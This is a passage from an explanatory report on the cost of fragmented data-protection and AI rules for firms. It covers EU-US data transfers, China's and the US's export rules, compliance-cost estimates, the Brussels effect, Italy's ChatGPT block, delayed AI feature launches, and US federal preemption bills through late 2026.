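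The framework faced a second threat on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that firms make under the framework, and the EU's 2023 decision relies on the agency's independence. In a letter of 31 July, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), EDPB chair Anu Talus asked the European Commission to assess the ruling's effect. She pointed out that the 2023 decision expressly mentions the old limits on removal, and that the GDPR lists an independent authority among the elements for judging adequacy.

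Max Schrems, honorary chair of the campaign group noyb, brought the cases against both earlier deals. In noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, he calls on the Commission to withdraw the decision. The group also argues that the Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about US surveillance, sits inside the Justice Department and that its independence rests only on an executive order that a president can change. In *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, Propp and Swire (2026) reject the claim that the ruling undoes this mechanism.

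EU and US officials say the Data Privacy Framework is sound. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that Alex Greenstein, the US official who runs the framework, told a conference that the ruling had no practical effect on enforcement and that complaints go through several other stages before reaching the FTC. This addresses the worry about enforcement in practice, but Talus is also concerned about the legal guarantee.

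The framework was still in force on 19 November 2026, with more than 3,700 participating firms. The law firm Skadden thinks the Commission is unlikely to repeal its decision, but that the Court of Justice could strike it down in Latombe's case (*Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026). Schrems has announced another challenge but had not filed it by the time of Duball's report.

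A cautious Munich employer would include both the framework and the standard clauses in its contract, so that one remains if the other is invalidated. How much this helps depends on why the framework was invalidated. A Commission official, Louisa Klingvall, told the conference that the *Slaughter* ruling does not affect the other transfer tools, which rely on other institutions for enforcement. But Latombe also challenges bulk data collection by US intelligence agencies. If he won on that ground, an employer using the clauses would have to assess the same US surveillance law that the court had just found inadequate.

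### China's export rules and the US bulk data rule

The EU's rules depend on whether the data will be safe at its destination, while China's depend more on how many people the data concerns and how sensitive it is. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's March 2024 provisions on cross-border data flows, a firm that exports non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people in a calendar year generally needs no special procedure. For 100,000 to one million people, it must file a standard contract or obtain a certification, and above one million it must pass a government security assessment. For sensitive data, such as health records, a firm needs the contract or certification to export data on even one person, and must pass the assessment once the data covers 10,000 people.

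If the vendor won a customer in Shanghai that sent 5,000 ordinary CVs a year to Texas, the customer would probably fall below the thresholds. If some of the CVs mentioned a disability, the customer would probably need the contract or certification for those. Operators of critical infrastructure and firms exporting what the government classes as "important data" face the security assessment whatever the volume.

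The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, which took effect on 8 April 2025, prohibits or restricts deals that give "countries of concern", including China and Russia, or people and firms tied to them, access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data. The threshold is more than 10,000 people for health data and more than 100,000 for combinations of personal identifiers. The rule applies even if the data is encrypted or names are removed. Firms may not sell the data to these recipients, but they may hire those people or firms as employees or suppliers if they meet federal security requirements.

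A name, email address and phone number on a CV do not count as sensitive identifiers by themselves, but they can once the vendor links them to an IP address, which an online application form normally records. A vendor with 150,000 American applicants on file could therefore let a reviewer in Manila read the Denver CVs, but would need the federal security measures before letting a reviewer in Shanghai read them. The US rule applies even if the Shanghai reviewer is the vendor's own employee, whom the EDPB's test would treat as part of the company.

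### Storage, processing and foreign authorities

A vendor that promises to keep data "in Europe" may store CVs in Frankfurt but send each one to a model in Texas for scoring. Or it may score them in Frankfurt too, but have logs or support staff elsewhere. Even if everything happens in Frankfurt and nobody outside the EU can see the data, a foreign government may still be able to demand it.

A government can order a company under its jurisdiction to hand over data stored abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their possession, custody or control, wherever they store it. A Texas vendor therefore can't refuse a valid order for a CV on the ground that it is stored in Frankfurt.

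The EDPB gives the example of a Danish company that hires an EU subsidiary of a non-EU group to process data. The data stays in the EU and the parent has no access to it, but the subsidiary is subject to a foreign law that applies extraterritorially. Hiring the subsidiary is not a transfer, but disclosing the data under a foreign order would be. If the subsidiary acted against the Danish company's instructions, it would also become a controller. The Danish company must consider these risks before signing, because the GDPR lets it use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

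Encryption protects stored CVs from a foreign order if only the employer holds the key. It helps much less with an AI service, because the model normally needs the unencrypted CV to score it. Specialised chips can keep data encrypted in memory during processing, but the employer then has to trust the chip's design and the vendor's set-up. Choosing a vendor that no foreign company controls, or running the model on the employer's own machines, is more robust but narrows the choice of product. For most CVs the risk of a foreign order is probably slight, and an employer might reasonably accept it, though a defence contractor recruiting engineers might not.

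### What localisation costs

Cisco (2026), which sells networking equipment, surveyed more than 5,200 IT, technology and security professionals with privacy responsibilities in 12 countries in September 2025. Of these, 85% said that data localisation adds cost, complexity and risk to cross-border services. Global companies were more likely than single-market companies to report higher compliance and service costs (77% against 63%), duplicated infrastructure (72% against 59%) and slower deployments (67% against 56%). AI seems to be adding to demand for localisation, since 81% reported an increase because of generative AI and AI agents.

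The survey records what people who deal with these rules think of them, but it doesn't measure the cost. A firm that rented one extra server and a firm that built a data centre could give the same answer. The 85% figure also comes from a single statement that combined cost, complexity and risk. Respondents agreed with nearly everything they were asked, with 86% saying local storage was more secure and 99% reporting some benefit from privacy spending. Cisco also has an interest in the results, because it argues for harmonised rules that would make global services easier to sell.

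The gap between the two groups is better evidence than either percentage, because a general tendency among respondents to agree would raise both. Global companies' figures were 9 to 14 points higher on all six difficulties in the survey. Part of that gap may reflect company size or industry, which the published comparison doesn't separate out.

In *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025), the OECD and the World Trade Organization simulated the world economy under different data rules. They assumed that restrictions make trade more expensive, while safeguards increase trust and so encourage people to buy. If every country fully restricted data flows, global GDP would be about 4.5% lower and exports about 8.5% lower. If every country abolished its rules, GDP would also fall, by nearly 1%, because lost trust would outweigh cheaper trade. If every country combined open flows with safeguards,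 GDP would rise by about 1.8%.

No government proposes closing its borders to all data, so the 4.5% figure is an outer limit rather than a forecast. The finding that abolition would be harmful depends heavily on the assumed value of trust, which is hard to measure. The model describes whole economies, so the Texas vendor can't use its results to work out whether a server in Frankfurt would pay for itself.

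## What each added jurisdiction costs, and when firms adapt, standardise or stay out

The Texas vendor can answer its own version of the question with a much smaller model than the OECD's. Suppose that complying with one jurisdiction's rules costs an amount *f*, and that the firm can reuse a share *s* of the work in the next jurisdiction. With *n* jurisdictions, the total is:

*f* + (*n* − 1)(1 − *s*)*f*

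A firm pays the full cost of compliance in its first jurisdiction, and in each later one it pays only for the new work required. The vendor can reuse its applicant records almost anywhere, but not its EU conformity assessment.

As an invented example, let *f* be $60,000 and *s* be 0.65. Each added jurisdiction then costs $21,000, and six cost $165,000 in total, instead of the $360,000 the vendor would pay if it started again each time. This compliance cost is fixed regardless of the number of customers, so it is a larger burden per sale for a smaller firm.

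| Jurisdictions | Total with no reuse | Total with 65% reuse | Per customer, with 100 customers | Per customer, with 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $600 | $6.00 |
| 3 | $180,000 | $102,000 | $1,020 | $10.20 |
| 6 | $360,000 | $165,000 | $1,650 | $16.50 |
| 7 | $420,000 | $186,000 | $1,860 | $18.60 |

The model also separates the cost of regulation from the cost of the patchwork. If all six jurisdictions had the same rules and accepted the same paperwork, the vendor would pay $60,000 once. It pays the other $105,000 because the rules differ.

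If a seventh market would earn the vendor $20,000 before compliance costs, but entering it costs $21,000, the vendor stays out. If the vendor could reuse 67% of its compliance work instead of 65%, entry would cost $19,800 and become just worthwhile. Small differences between laws, such as when one regulator won't accept a form prepared for another, can therefore keep a firm out of a market.

A firm should also judge markets in groups. For example, a new vendor might earn $40,000 in each of several jurisdictions, while entering the first costs $60,000 and each of the next two adds $21,000. It would lose $20,000 by entering one market and $1,000 by entering two, but make $18,000 by entering three. A firm that assessed each market alone would never enter any of them, and a firm without the money to enter three at once might not be able to start.

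The model is crude in several ways. The amount of compliance work a firm can reuse differs between pairs of jurisdictions, and a vendor that has prepared for Colorado is closer to ready for California than for Germany. Some costs grow with use, such as paying people to reconsider rejected applications. Localisation adds spending that can't be reused in other jurisdictions. And when a legislature rewrites its law, as Colorado's did in 2026, the firm pays part of *f* again.

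### The three responses

A firm facing different rules can adapt the product to each region, sell one version that meets the strictest rules everywhere, or stay out of some markets. The choice between adapting and standardising depends on the yearly cost of keeping a separate version and the profit lost by following the strictest rule in places that don't require it. The yearly cost includes engineering, testing and the risk of serving the wrong version to a user.

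Standardising makes sense when the profit given up is smaller than the cost of a second version. Colorado's explanation letter is a good candidate. If running separate procedures for rejected applicants in Denver and Munich costs $8,000 a year, and sending everyone the Colorado letter costs $3,000, the vendor should send everyone the letter. (These figures are invented too.)

Adapting makes sense when dropping a practice everywhere would cost more than changing it for one market. Suppose training on old applications improves the vendor's model and earns it $150,000 a year. If keeping German applications out of the training data costs $30,000, the vendor will exclude them and keep training on American ones.

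Staying out makes sense when a market's expected profit is below the cost of the new compliance work plus the cheaper of the other two options. After the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked readers in the EU. European readers brought an American city newspaper little advertising money, so almost any compliance cost was too high. A firm can also withhold a single feature while selling the rest of the product, or it can wait. Waiting loses the firm little money if it expects a regulator to clarify the rules soon, but a lot if a rival is already in the market.

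The profit a firm gives up by standardising grows with its number of customers, while the cost of a second version mostly does not. A very large firm therefore has more reason to build regional versions, and a mid-sized one to ship a single strict version. The smallest firms are the most likely to stay out. Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* and named fragmented regulation and the burden on smaller firms as two of three connected problems, and the model shows why those two go together.

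### The Brussels effect and its limits

The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, which happens when firms apply them worldwide or other governments copy them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term and set out the conditions for it in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The market must be too large to abandon, its regulator must be able to enforce strict rules, the people protected must be unable to move elsewhere, and firms must find it impractical to make separate versions for different markets. In the model's terms, the firm earns far more in the EU than it spends on compliance, and a second version would cost more than standardising.

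The GDPR led some firms, but not all, to extend its protections worldwide. In May 2018 Microsoft said it would give consumers everywhere the law's main rights, such as seeing and deleting their data. A month earlier, Facebook had confirmed it would move about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish company's terms to its American company's, which took them outside the GDPR's reach. Both firms were large and needed the European market. But Facebook earned nearly all its money from targeted advertising, so strict rules on personal data threatened far more of its profit than of Microsoft's, and moving users to another company's terms cost it little.

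Whether an AI firm adapts or standardises depends largely on which stage of the work a rule governs. A developer chooses training data once, before it has any customers, and training a second large model for one region is expensive. Rules on training are therefore hard to confine to Europe, unless the developer withholds the model there. Notices, default settings and age checks are easy to vary, because the service can usually tell which country a user is in. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected firms to apply some of the AI Act's requirements abroad, especially those for high-risk systems. The ranking vendor partly fits that prediction, since it would probably use the same bias tests and event logs everywhere, but it does not need a CE mark to sell to employers in Denver.

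Firms that standardise on European practice because they expect other governments to copy it risk guessing wrongly. Colorado's 2024 act resembled the EU's approach, but in 2026 the state's legislature removed the duties closest to the EU's, before they had ever applied.

### Where the 17% figure comes from

People who argue about the cost of AI law often cite an estimate that compliance adds up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) calculated it in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, for the European Commission, which was then preparing the AI Act. They listed the tasks a provider would have to do on training data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness, and estimated that these would take about 343 hours of labour a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Bought-in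 data, security testing and a fifth of a staff post added €18,300. The total of €29,277 is 17.22% of €170,000, their value for a typical AI system.

CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, explained in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the percentage covers only high-risk systems at firms that did none of the required work already. The researchers assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. When they allowed for what firms already did, the cost fell to €18,629, or 11%. For this estimate, they assumed that existing practice could save a sector at most half the cost, and that sectors handling more data would save more.

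The 17% figure may be too low in other respects. Experts at a workshop for the study said €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn. Doubling the wage for just those 343 hours would raise the figure to about 24%. The 17% also leaves out the quality management system, a set of documented procedures for controlling how a firm designs and checks its products, which the Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. CEPS put the cost of creating one from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. For a vendor whose only product cost €170,000 to build, the quality management system would cost more than the product.

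Others used these numbers to make much larger claims. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* announced a report by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act. The €31 billion matches the sum of the original study's high-growth forecast for 2021 to 2025, assuming that the law covers every AI system and that no firm already does any of the required work. If the law covers 10% of systems and the cost of work firms already do is excluded, the same tables add up to between €1.0 billion and €2.4 billion. CEPS called the €31 billion figure a gross exaggeration.

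The report's other headline figure, up to €400,000 for a small firm with one high-risk product, is easier to defend. It adds the highest set-up cost of a quality system to a year's maintenance. A critic quoted by Tech Monitor called this a "truly exceptional case", because most such companies already came under product safety law and had quality systems. That may be right for makers of medical devices or lifts, but it is much less convincing for a firm that sells recruitment software, which product safety law has hardly touched. CEPS makes a better point, that a firm pays to set up the system once and can use it for later products.

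Haataja and Bryson (2021) pointed out in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that the Commission's impact assessment relied on the study but left out some of its costs. The two documents therefore give different figures and shouldn't be cited as one.

The 17% figure is still repeated without its conditions. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) gives it as a share of an AI system's total cost, and adds that the percentage would be higher for firms selling in several jurisdictions. It would be, but by less than simple addition suggests, because some of the work carries over from one jurisdiction to the next. ACT | The App Association (2025), a US trade group, used the figure to suggest what American state laws might cost small businesses. Colorado's current act requires no conformity assessment, quality system or risk management programme, so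 a European estimate based on different duties is a poor guide to the cost of complying with it.

A percentage also depends on what the firm spent on the system. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, put the cost of compliance for general-purpose models, the large systems on which other products run, at 0.07% to 1.34% of the capital cost of building one in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It made cautious assumptions: San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months, and a model that fails its first external evaluation. The estimate was based on a European Parliament draft that differs from the final law. Even so, the gap between these figures and 17% is what a fixed cost would produce. Five salaries for three months are small compared with the cost of training a leading model, but a serious expense for a firm with one €170,000 product.

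### What estimates of differing rules assume

Those figures estimate *f*, but the cost of differing rules depends on *s*, on which there is much less evidence. One of the few attempts to measure it comes from Canada, where federal and provincial rules on AI overlap. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, reports data from 15 organisations: five federal bodies, five provincial ones and five private firms working in several provinces. Those that assessed each jurisdiction separately spent 12 to 16 weeks per system and produced three to five sets of documents, whose content overlapped by 60–70%. Where they lacked in-house expertise, outside help cost $45,000 to $75,000 per system for all jurisdictions combined.

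The overlap is close to the invented 65% above but only weakly supports that figure. Etemad works for the company that develops the compliance framework the paper proposes, and the methods description doesn't explain how he chose the 15 organisations. Overlapping text also isn't necessarily reusable work, since two documents can share most of their content and still each need a separate lawyer, format and signature. Etemad notes that the sets differed in structure and terminology. The claim that the framework shortens the work to six to eight weeks comes from hypothetical scenarios. It is also almost exactly what the formula gives for four jurisdictions at three to four weeks each with 65% reuse, so it adds no separate evidence.

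California's official estimate is more thorough, but it covers a whole package of rules, including those on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments as well as automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August 2025, puts the cost of the package at $4.8 billion over ten years for 52,326 businesses. A typical business would pay between $6,058 and $65,312 at the start and $20,431 a year afterwards.

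The ADMT rules account for only a small part of this. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that an earlier, broader draft of the whole package would cost $3.5 billion in the first year, with the ADMT rules costing $125 million to $250 million a year. The agency then narrowed the rules, which cut the ten-year total from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). According to the agency's statement of reasons, it did this by dropping decisions with human involvement from the definition of ADMT and by requiring firms to document fewer items in a risk assessment. The ranking vendor's customers in Sacramento save money mainly because of the first change.

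The official figures are not fully consistent. If businesses shared $4.8 billion equally, each would pay about $9,200 a year, less than half the "typical" ongoing cost, presumably because many firms escape the more expensive duties. The form also lists a "less stringent" alternative that would cost $7.8 billion, more than the rules the agency adopted, which suggests that the agency did not recalculate the alternatives after narrowing its own proposal. The estimated benefits are $282 billion over ten years. *CPPA board finalizes long awaited ADMT risk assessment rules*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes them largely to fewer cybercrimes as a result of the audits and risk assessments, so an employer that ranks applicants has little reason to count them as a return on its notices and appeals. The state's main business lobby, CalChamber, called the economic analysis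 "paper-thin".

Business groups have also overstated the costs. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cited a cost of nearly $16,000 a year for each small business in California, then described 29.2 million small businesses in other states as absorbing significant costs to operate everywhere. His per-firm figure is slightly below the official $16,377. But the agency expects the rules to reach between 6,915 and 27,659 small businesses, because the privacy statute exempts firms below thresholds such as about $28 million in revenue. Crenshaw gave the example of a coffee shop, which would almost certainly be exempt.

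The best-known estimate of what the patchwork costs comes from ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (January 2022), which calculated that 50 state laws could cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small firms. MediaPost's *Privacy Pastiche* gives the yearly range as $98 billion to $112 billion, and reports that ITIF put the cost of California's law alone at $78 billion a year, $32 billion of it outside the state. ITIF is a Washington think tank that supports a single federal law and receives money from technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Its affiliate, the Center for Data Innovation, produced the €31 billion figure for the EU.

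The trillion-dollar total assumes that each of the 50 states writes unique rules, as Biometric Update's *Maybe if federal lawmakers saw that their biometric data is endangered* spells out. Most of the states that have passed general privacy laws have followed a similar template, though California's law differs more. In the small model, with *f* at $60,000, a firm in all 50 states pays $3 million if it can reuse nothing and about $1.1 million if it can reuse 65%. The trillion-dollar total is therefore best read as the cost of a patchwork far more varied than the one that exists. It also includes losses from less efficient markets, which are harder to check than compliance costs.

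CCIA, an association of computer and communications companies, estimates a gain of about $600 billion from replacing state AI rules with federal ones. One part of the estimate multiplies a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI by an assumed 20% rise in adoption under harmonised rules. The result is a 3% gain, worth $39 billion in federal contracts, but nobody has measured the 20%. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, from AEI, a Washington think tank, calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its alternative was to have ChatGPT, Claude and Grok act as compliance officers and estimate the hours, but this also relies on unchecked assumptions.

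### Italy's block on ChatGPT

A few episodes show what firms have actually done, beyond these estimates of what they might do. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, produced inaccurate information about individuals and did not check users' ages. All these objections were based on the GDPR, since the AI Act was not yet law.

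The order limited data processing, with no mention of blocking a website. But a chatbot can't answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI had little choice but to close the service to Italian users. The Garante listed the changes it wanted, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

OpenAI's changes differed in where they applied. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. People across Europe received a form to object to the use of their data for training. Users everywhere received a setting that kept their conversations out of training, although OpenAI did not say that it had added this because of Italy. Firms adapt a product to one country when they can confine the change there at low cost, as OpenAI could with the age button. The Garante closed its investigation in December 2024 with a €15 million fine, which OpenAI called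 disproportionate and said it would appeal.

Because the block came suddenly and affected one country, economists could use it as an experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Italian programmers' output with the change in other European countries. Italian output fell by about half relative to the others in the first two business days, then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks.

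*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers covering more than 36,000 users, makes that result much less clear. It found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The first figure is therefore not a reliable measure of the effect of losing ChatGPT. It may partly reflect two days of disruption, when people were looking for ways round the block.

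Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI had share returns roughly 9% lower during the block than less exposed ones. This is a large effect for losing one tool for four weeks while rivals such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot were still available. Investors may have been pricing in the chance of longer or wider restrictions. If so, the result reflects fear of future rules more than damage from the block. All three studies concern a product in its first months, and firms that have since built AI into their daily work would probably lose more from a sudden block.

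### Features that arrived late or not at all

Large AI firms have repeatedly launched products later in Europe than elsewhere, and their explanations don't always match what the law required. A delay can result from an authority's order (as in Italy), a regulator's request, or the firm's own caution.

In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta paused its plan to train AI on the public posts of adults in Europe, although no authority had found the plan unlawful. Meta's assistant reached the EU in March 2025, well over a year after its American launch, as a text chatbot that had not been trained on European users' data. The company blamed Europe's complex regulatory system for the delay. In May 2025, after Meta had improved its notices and its objection form, the Irish regulator let the training go ahead, and a court in Cologne refused to stop it. The GDPR had required better safeguards,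 and much of the year's delay in training was spent working out which ones would be enough.

Meta withheld some of its downloadable models from the EU. In July 2024 it said the EU would not get its upcoming models that handle images as well as text, and called the regulatory environment unpredictable. It told the news site Axios that its concern was training under the GDPR, not the AI Act. The licence for Llama 4, from April 2025, still denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use these models directly, but let Europeans use products that others had built on them. No regulator had demanded this restriction. Since Meta gave the models away, it lost little direct income by withholding them.

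OpenAI often adapts after a short wait. In April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, except in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where it said it needed further external reviews to comply with local rules. It released the feature there within weeks, but users had to switch it on themselves. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether a user was under 18, and said the EU rollout would come slightly later because of regional requirements. In the same month it opened ChatGPT Health, which can use people's medical and fitness data, only to users outside the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

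The list of countries a company excludes is often better evidence of its reasons than its own explanation. The UK and Switzerland are outside the EU AI Act and the EU's competition rules, but both have privacy laws close to the GDPR. When a company excludes the EU, the UK and Switzerland, privacy law is the most likely legal reason. This fits ChatGPT Health, since health data is a special category under the GDPR, although medical device rules may also have contributed.

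In June 2024, Apple said it would not release Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, or iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac, in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rivals' products work with their own. Apple argued that opening the features to others could endanger users' privacy and security. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the UK in December 2024 and in the EU in spring 2025.

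Under the Digital Markets Act, Apple might have had to give competitors the same access to the iPhone as its own software had, but the Act did not prohibit any of these features. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took Apple's announcement as an admission that the features would shut out competitors. The delay may also have cost Apple less than it seemed, because Apple Intelligence did not support French, German, Italian or Spanish until the same update that brought it to EU iPhones.

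In September 2025 Apple withheld another AI feature from the EU, the live translation of conversations through its AirPods earphones, and again blamed the Digital Markets Act. It said it needed time to let other companies' earphones use the feature without exposing people's conversations. It later announced that EU users would get the feature in December, after extra engineering work. This cost came from competition law, even though Apple described the problem in terms of privacy. Counting Apple's features among AI products delayed by EU privacy rules would therefore overstate the effect of the GDPR. In the model's terms, Apple's main cost was the value it would lose by letting rivals onto the iPhone, rather than paperwork it could partly reuse elsewhere. That is why a company with a very large European business could still find it worthwhile to hold a feature back.

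## Attempts to replace many rules with one

In the invented example, differences between six jurisdictions' rules cost the ranking vendor $105,000. Governments can reduce such costs in several ways. In the US, Congress can override state law (preemption). The EU replaces national laws with one regulation for all its members. Countries that keep their own laws can accept each other's checks or base their rules on the same technical standards.

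### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it displaces. If it doesn't, courts can still set aside a state law that makes the federal one impossible to obey or that obstructs it. Occasionally they find federal regulation thorough enough to displace all state law in a field, but the field is usually small. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) notes that federal law displaced state regulation of the construction and operation of nuclear power plants but left many other state laws on those plants in force.

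A federal statute that preempts state law can set a ceiling, which state rules may not exceed, or a floor, which they may. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 is mostly a ceiling. California had passed a law, due to take effect on 1 January 2004, that required advertisers to get people's consent before emailing them. CAN-SPAM took effect the same day and replaced that requirement with a weaker one, letting advertisers email people until they opted out. The federal medical privacy rules issued under HIPAA, a 1996 statute, work as a floor. A state law that conflicts with them survives if it is "more stringent", for example because it gives patients better access to their own records.

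Congress sometimes removes state rules and puts nothing in their place. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" and reduced federal regulation of them. States kept their laws on airport zoning, lost luggage and many other matters.

### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on states enforcing almost any law aimed at AI, as part of a budget bill. Like the airline act, the ban came with no federal rules, but it covered a whole technology instead of a few well-understood subjects, which is why Bullock calls it unprecedented. Negotiators added an exception for laws that apply to everyone, proposed cutting the term to five years, and tied the ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade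 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Republicans tried again that November through the annual defence bill, but failed.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme.

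The executive order can't itself void a state law. The Constitution gives itself, treaties and federal laws precedence over state laws, but an executive order is an instruction to federal officials. It binds anyone else only as far as Congress or the Constitution has given the president power over the subject, and no statute lets him set aside state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days.

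A federal agency can do more, because Congress can give it power to make binding rules. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only announces how an agency reads existing law, and courts can read that law differently. A vendor that stopped preparing for Colorado's rules because of the order or the statement would be taking a large risk.

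### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop Colorado's 2024 AI act before it took effect, and the Justice Department joined the case. Neither could rely on the executive order, so both made constitutional arguments. xAI's main claim was that the act violated the First Amendment by compelling speech. The Justice Department argued that the act denied people equal protection because it pushed firms to adjust for race and sex while exempting efforts to increase diversity.

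Colorado replaced the act in May before any judge had decided these claims, so the case set no precedent that a firm could use against another state. The lawsuit may still have influenced Colorado, since the new act dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which the Justice Department had attacked. But the legislature had already postponed the act once, and businesses had lobbied against it since 2024, so the lawsuit was one of several pressures.

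### The bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a non-binding legislative framework recommending that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard".

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which cover the most powerful models, into national rules. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would also have displaced state laws that specifically regulate model development, such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. States would have kept their laws on how people deploy and use AI, and general laws such as those on civil rights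 and consumer privacy. The preemption would have ended after three years.

The House Democrats' commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology firms, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but harmful on balance because it displaced so much state law.

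On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and "catastrophic" risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to publish and follow a safety plan. The very largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers.

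Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and rules on their own purchases of AI. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for the preemption.

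Section 9 protects anyone who "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, but the federal duties apply only to firms that train frontier models. A state therefore could not require a catastrophic-risk report from a developer just below the federal threshold, even though that developer would have no federal duties. The clause on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only catastrophic ones. If courts read it literally, a state could not require the maker of a medical chatbot to report dangerous answers. The word "new" is also unclear. A court could read it as sparing existing duties, although the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

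The bill's timing is another weakness. ARI, an advocacy group that supports AI safety rules, objected that preemption would start immediately while the market for outside verifiers would take years to build. The bill's text supports the objection. Preemption under Section 9 has no delayed start, but the duty to publish a safety plan begins at least a year after enactment, and the duty to hire a verifier begins at least a year after the government licenses the first one.

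In September three senators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a separate bill. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. The senators had published no text, so it was unclear outside the talks which state laws the bill would override.

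Democrats won the House in the November midterm elections. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. It includes what she calls "floor preemption", which would keep state laws in force if they are more protective than the bill. The full text had not yet been published, according to Targeted News Service.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Federal rules in their place | How long | Position in early December 2026 |
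|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Almost all laws aimed at AI | None | Ten years, with five proposed later | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| House draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models | Safety plans, audits and whistleblower protection for frontier developers | Three years | Its sponsors moved on to the FRONTIER Act |
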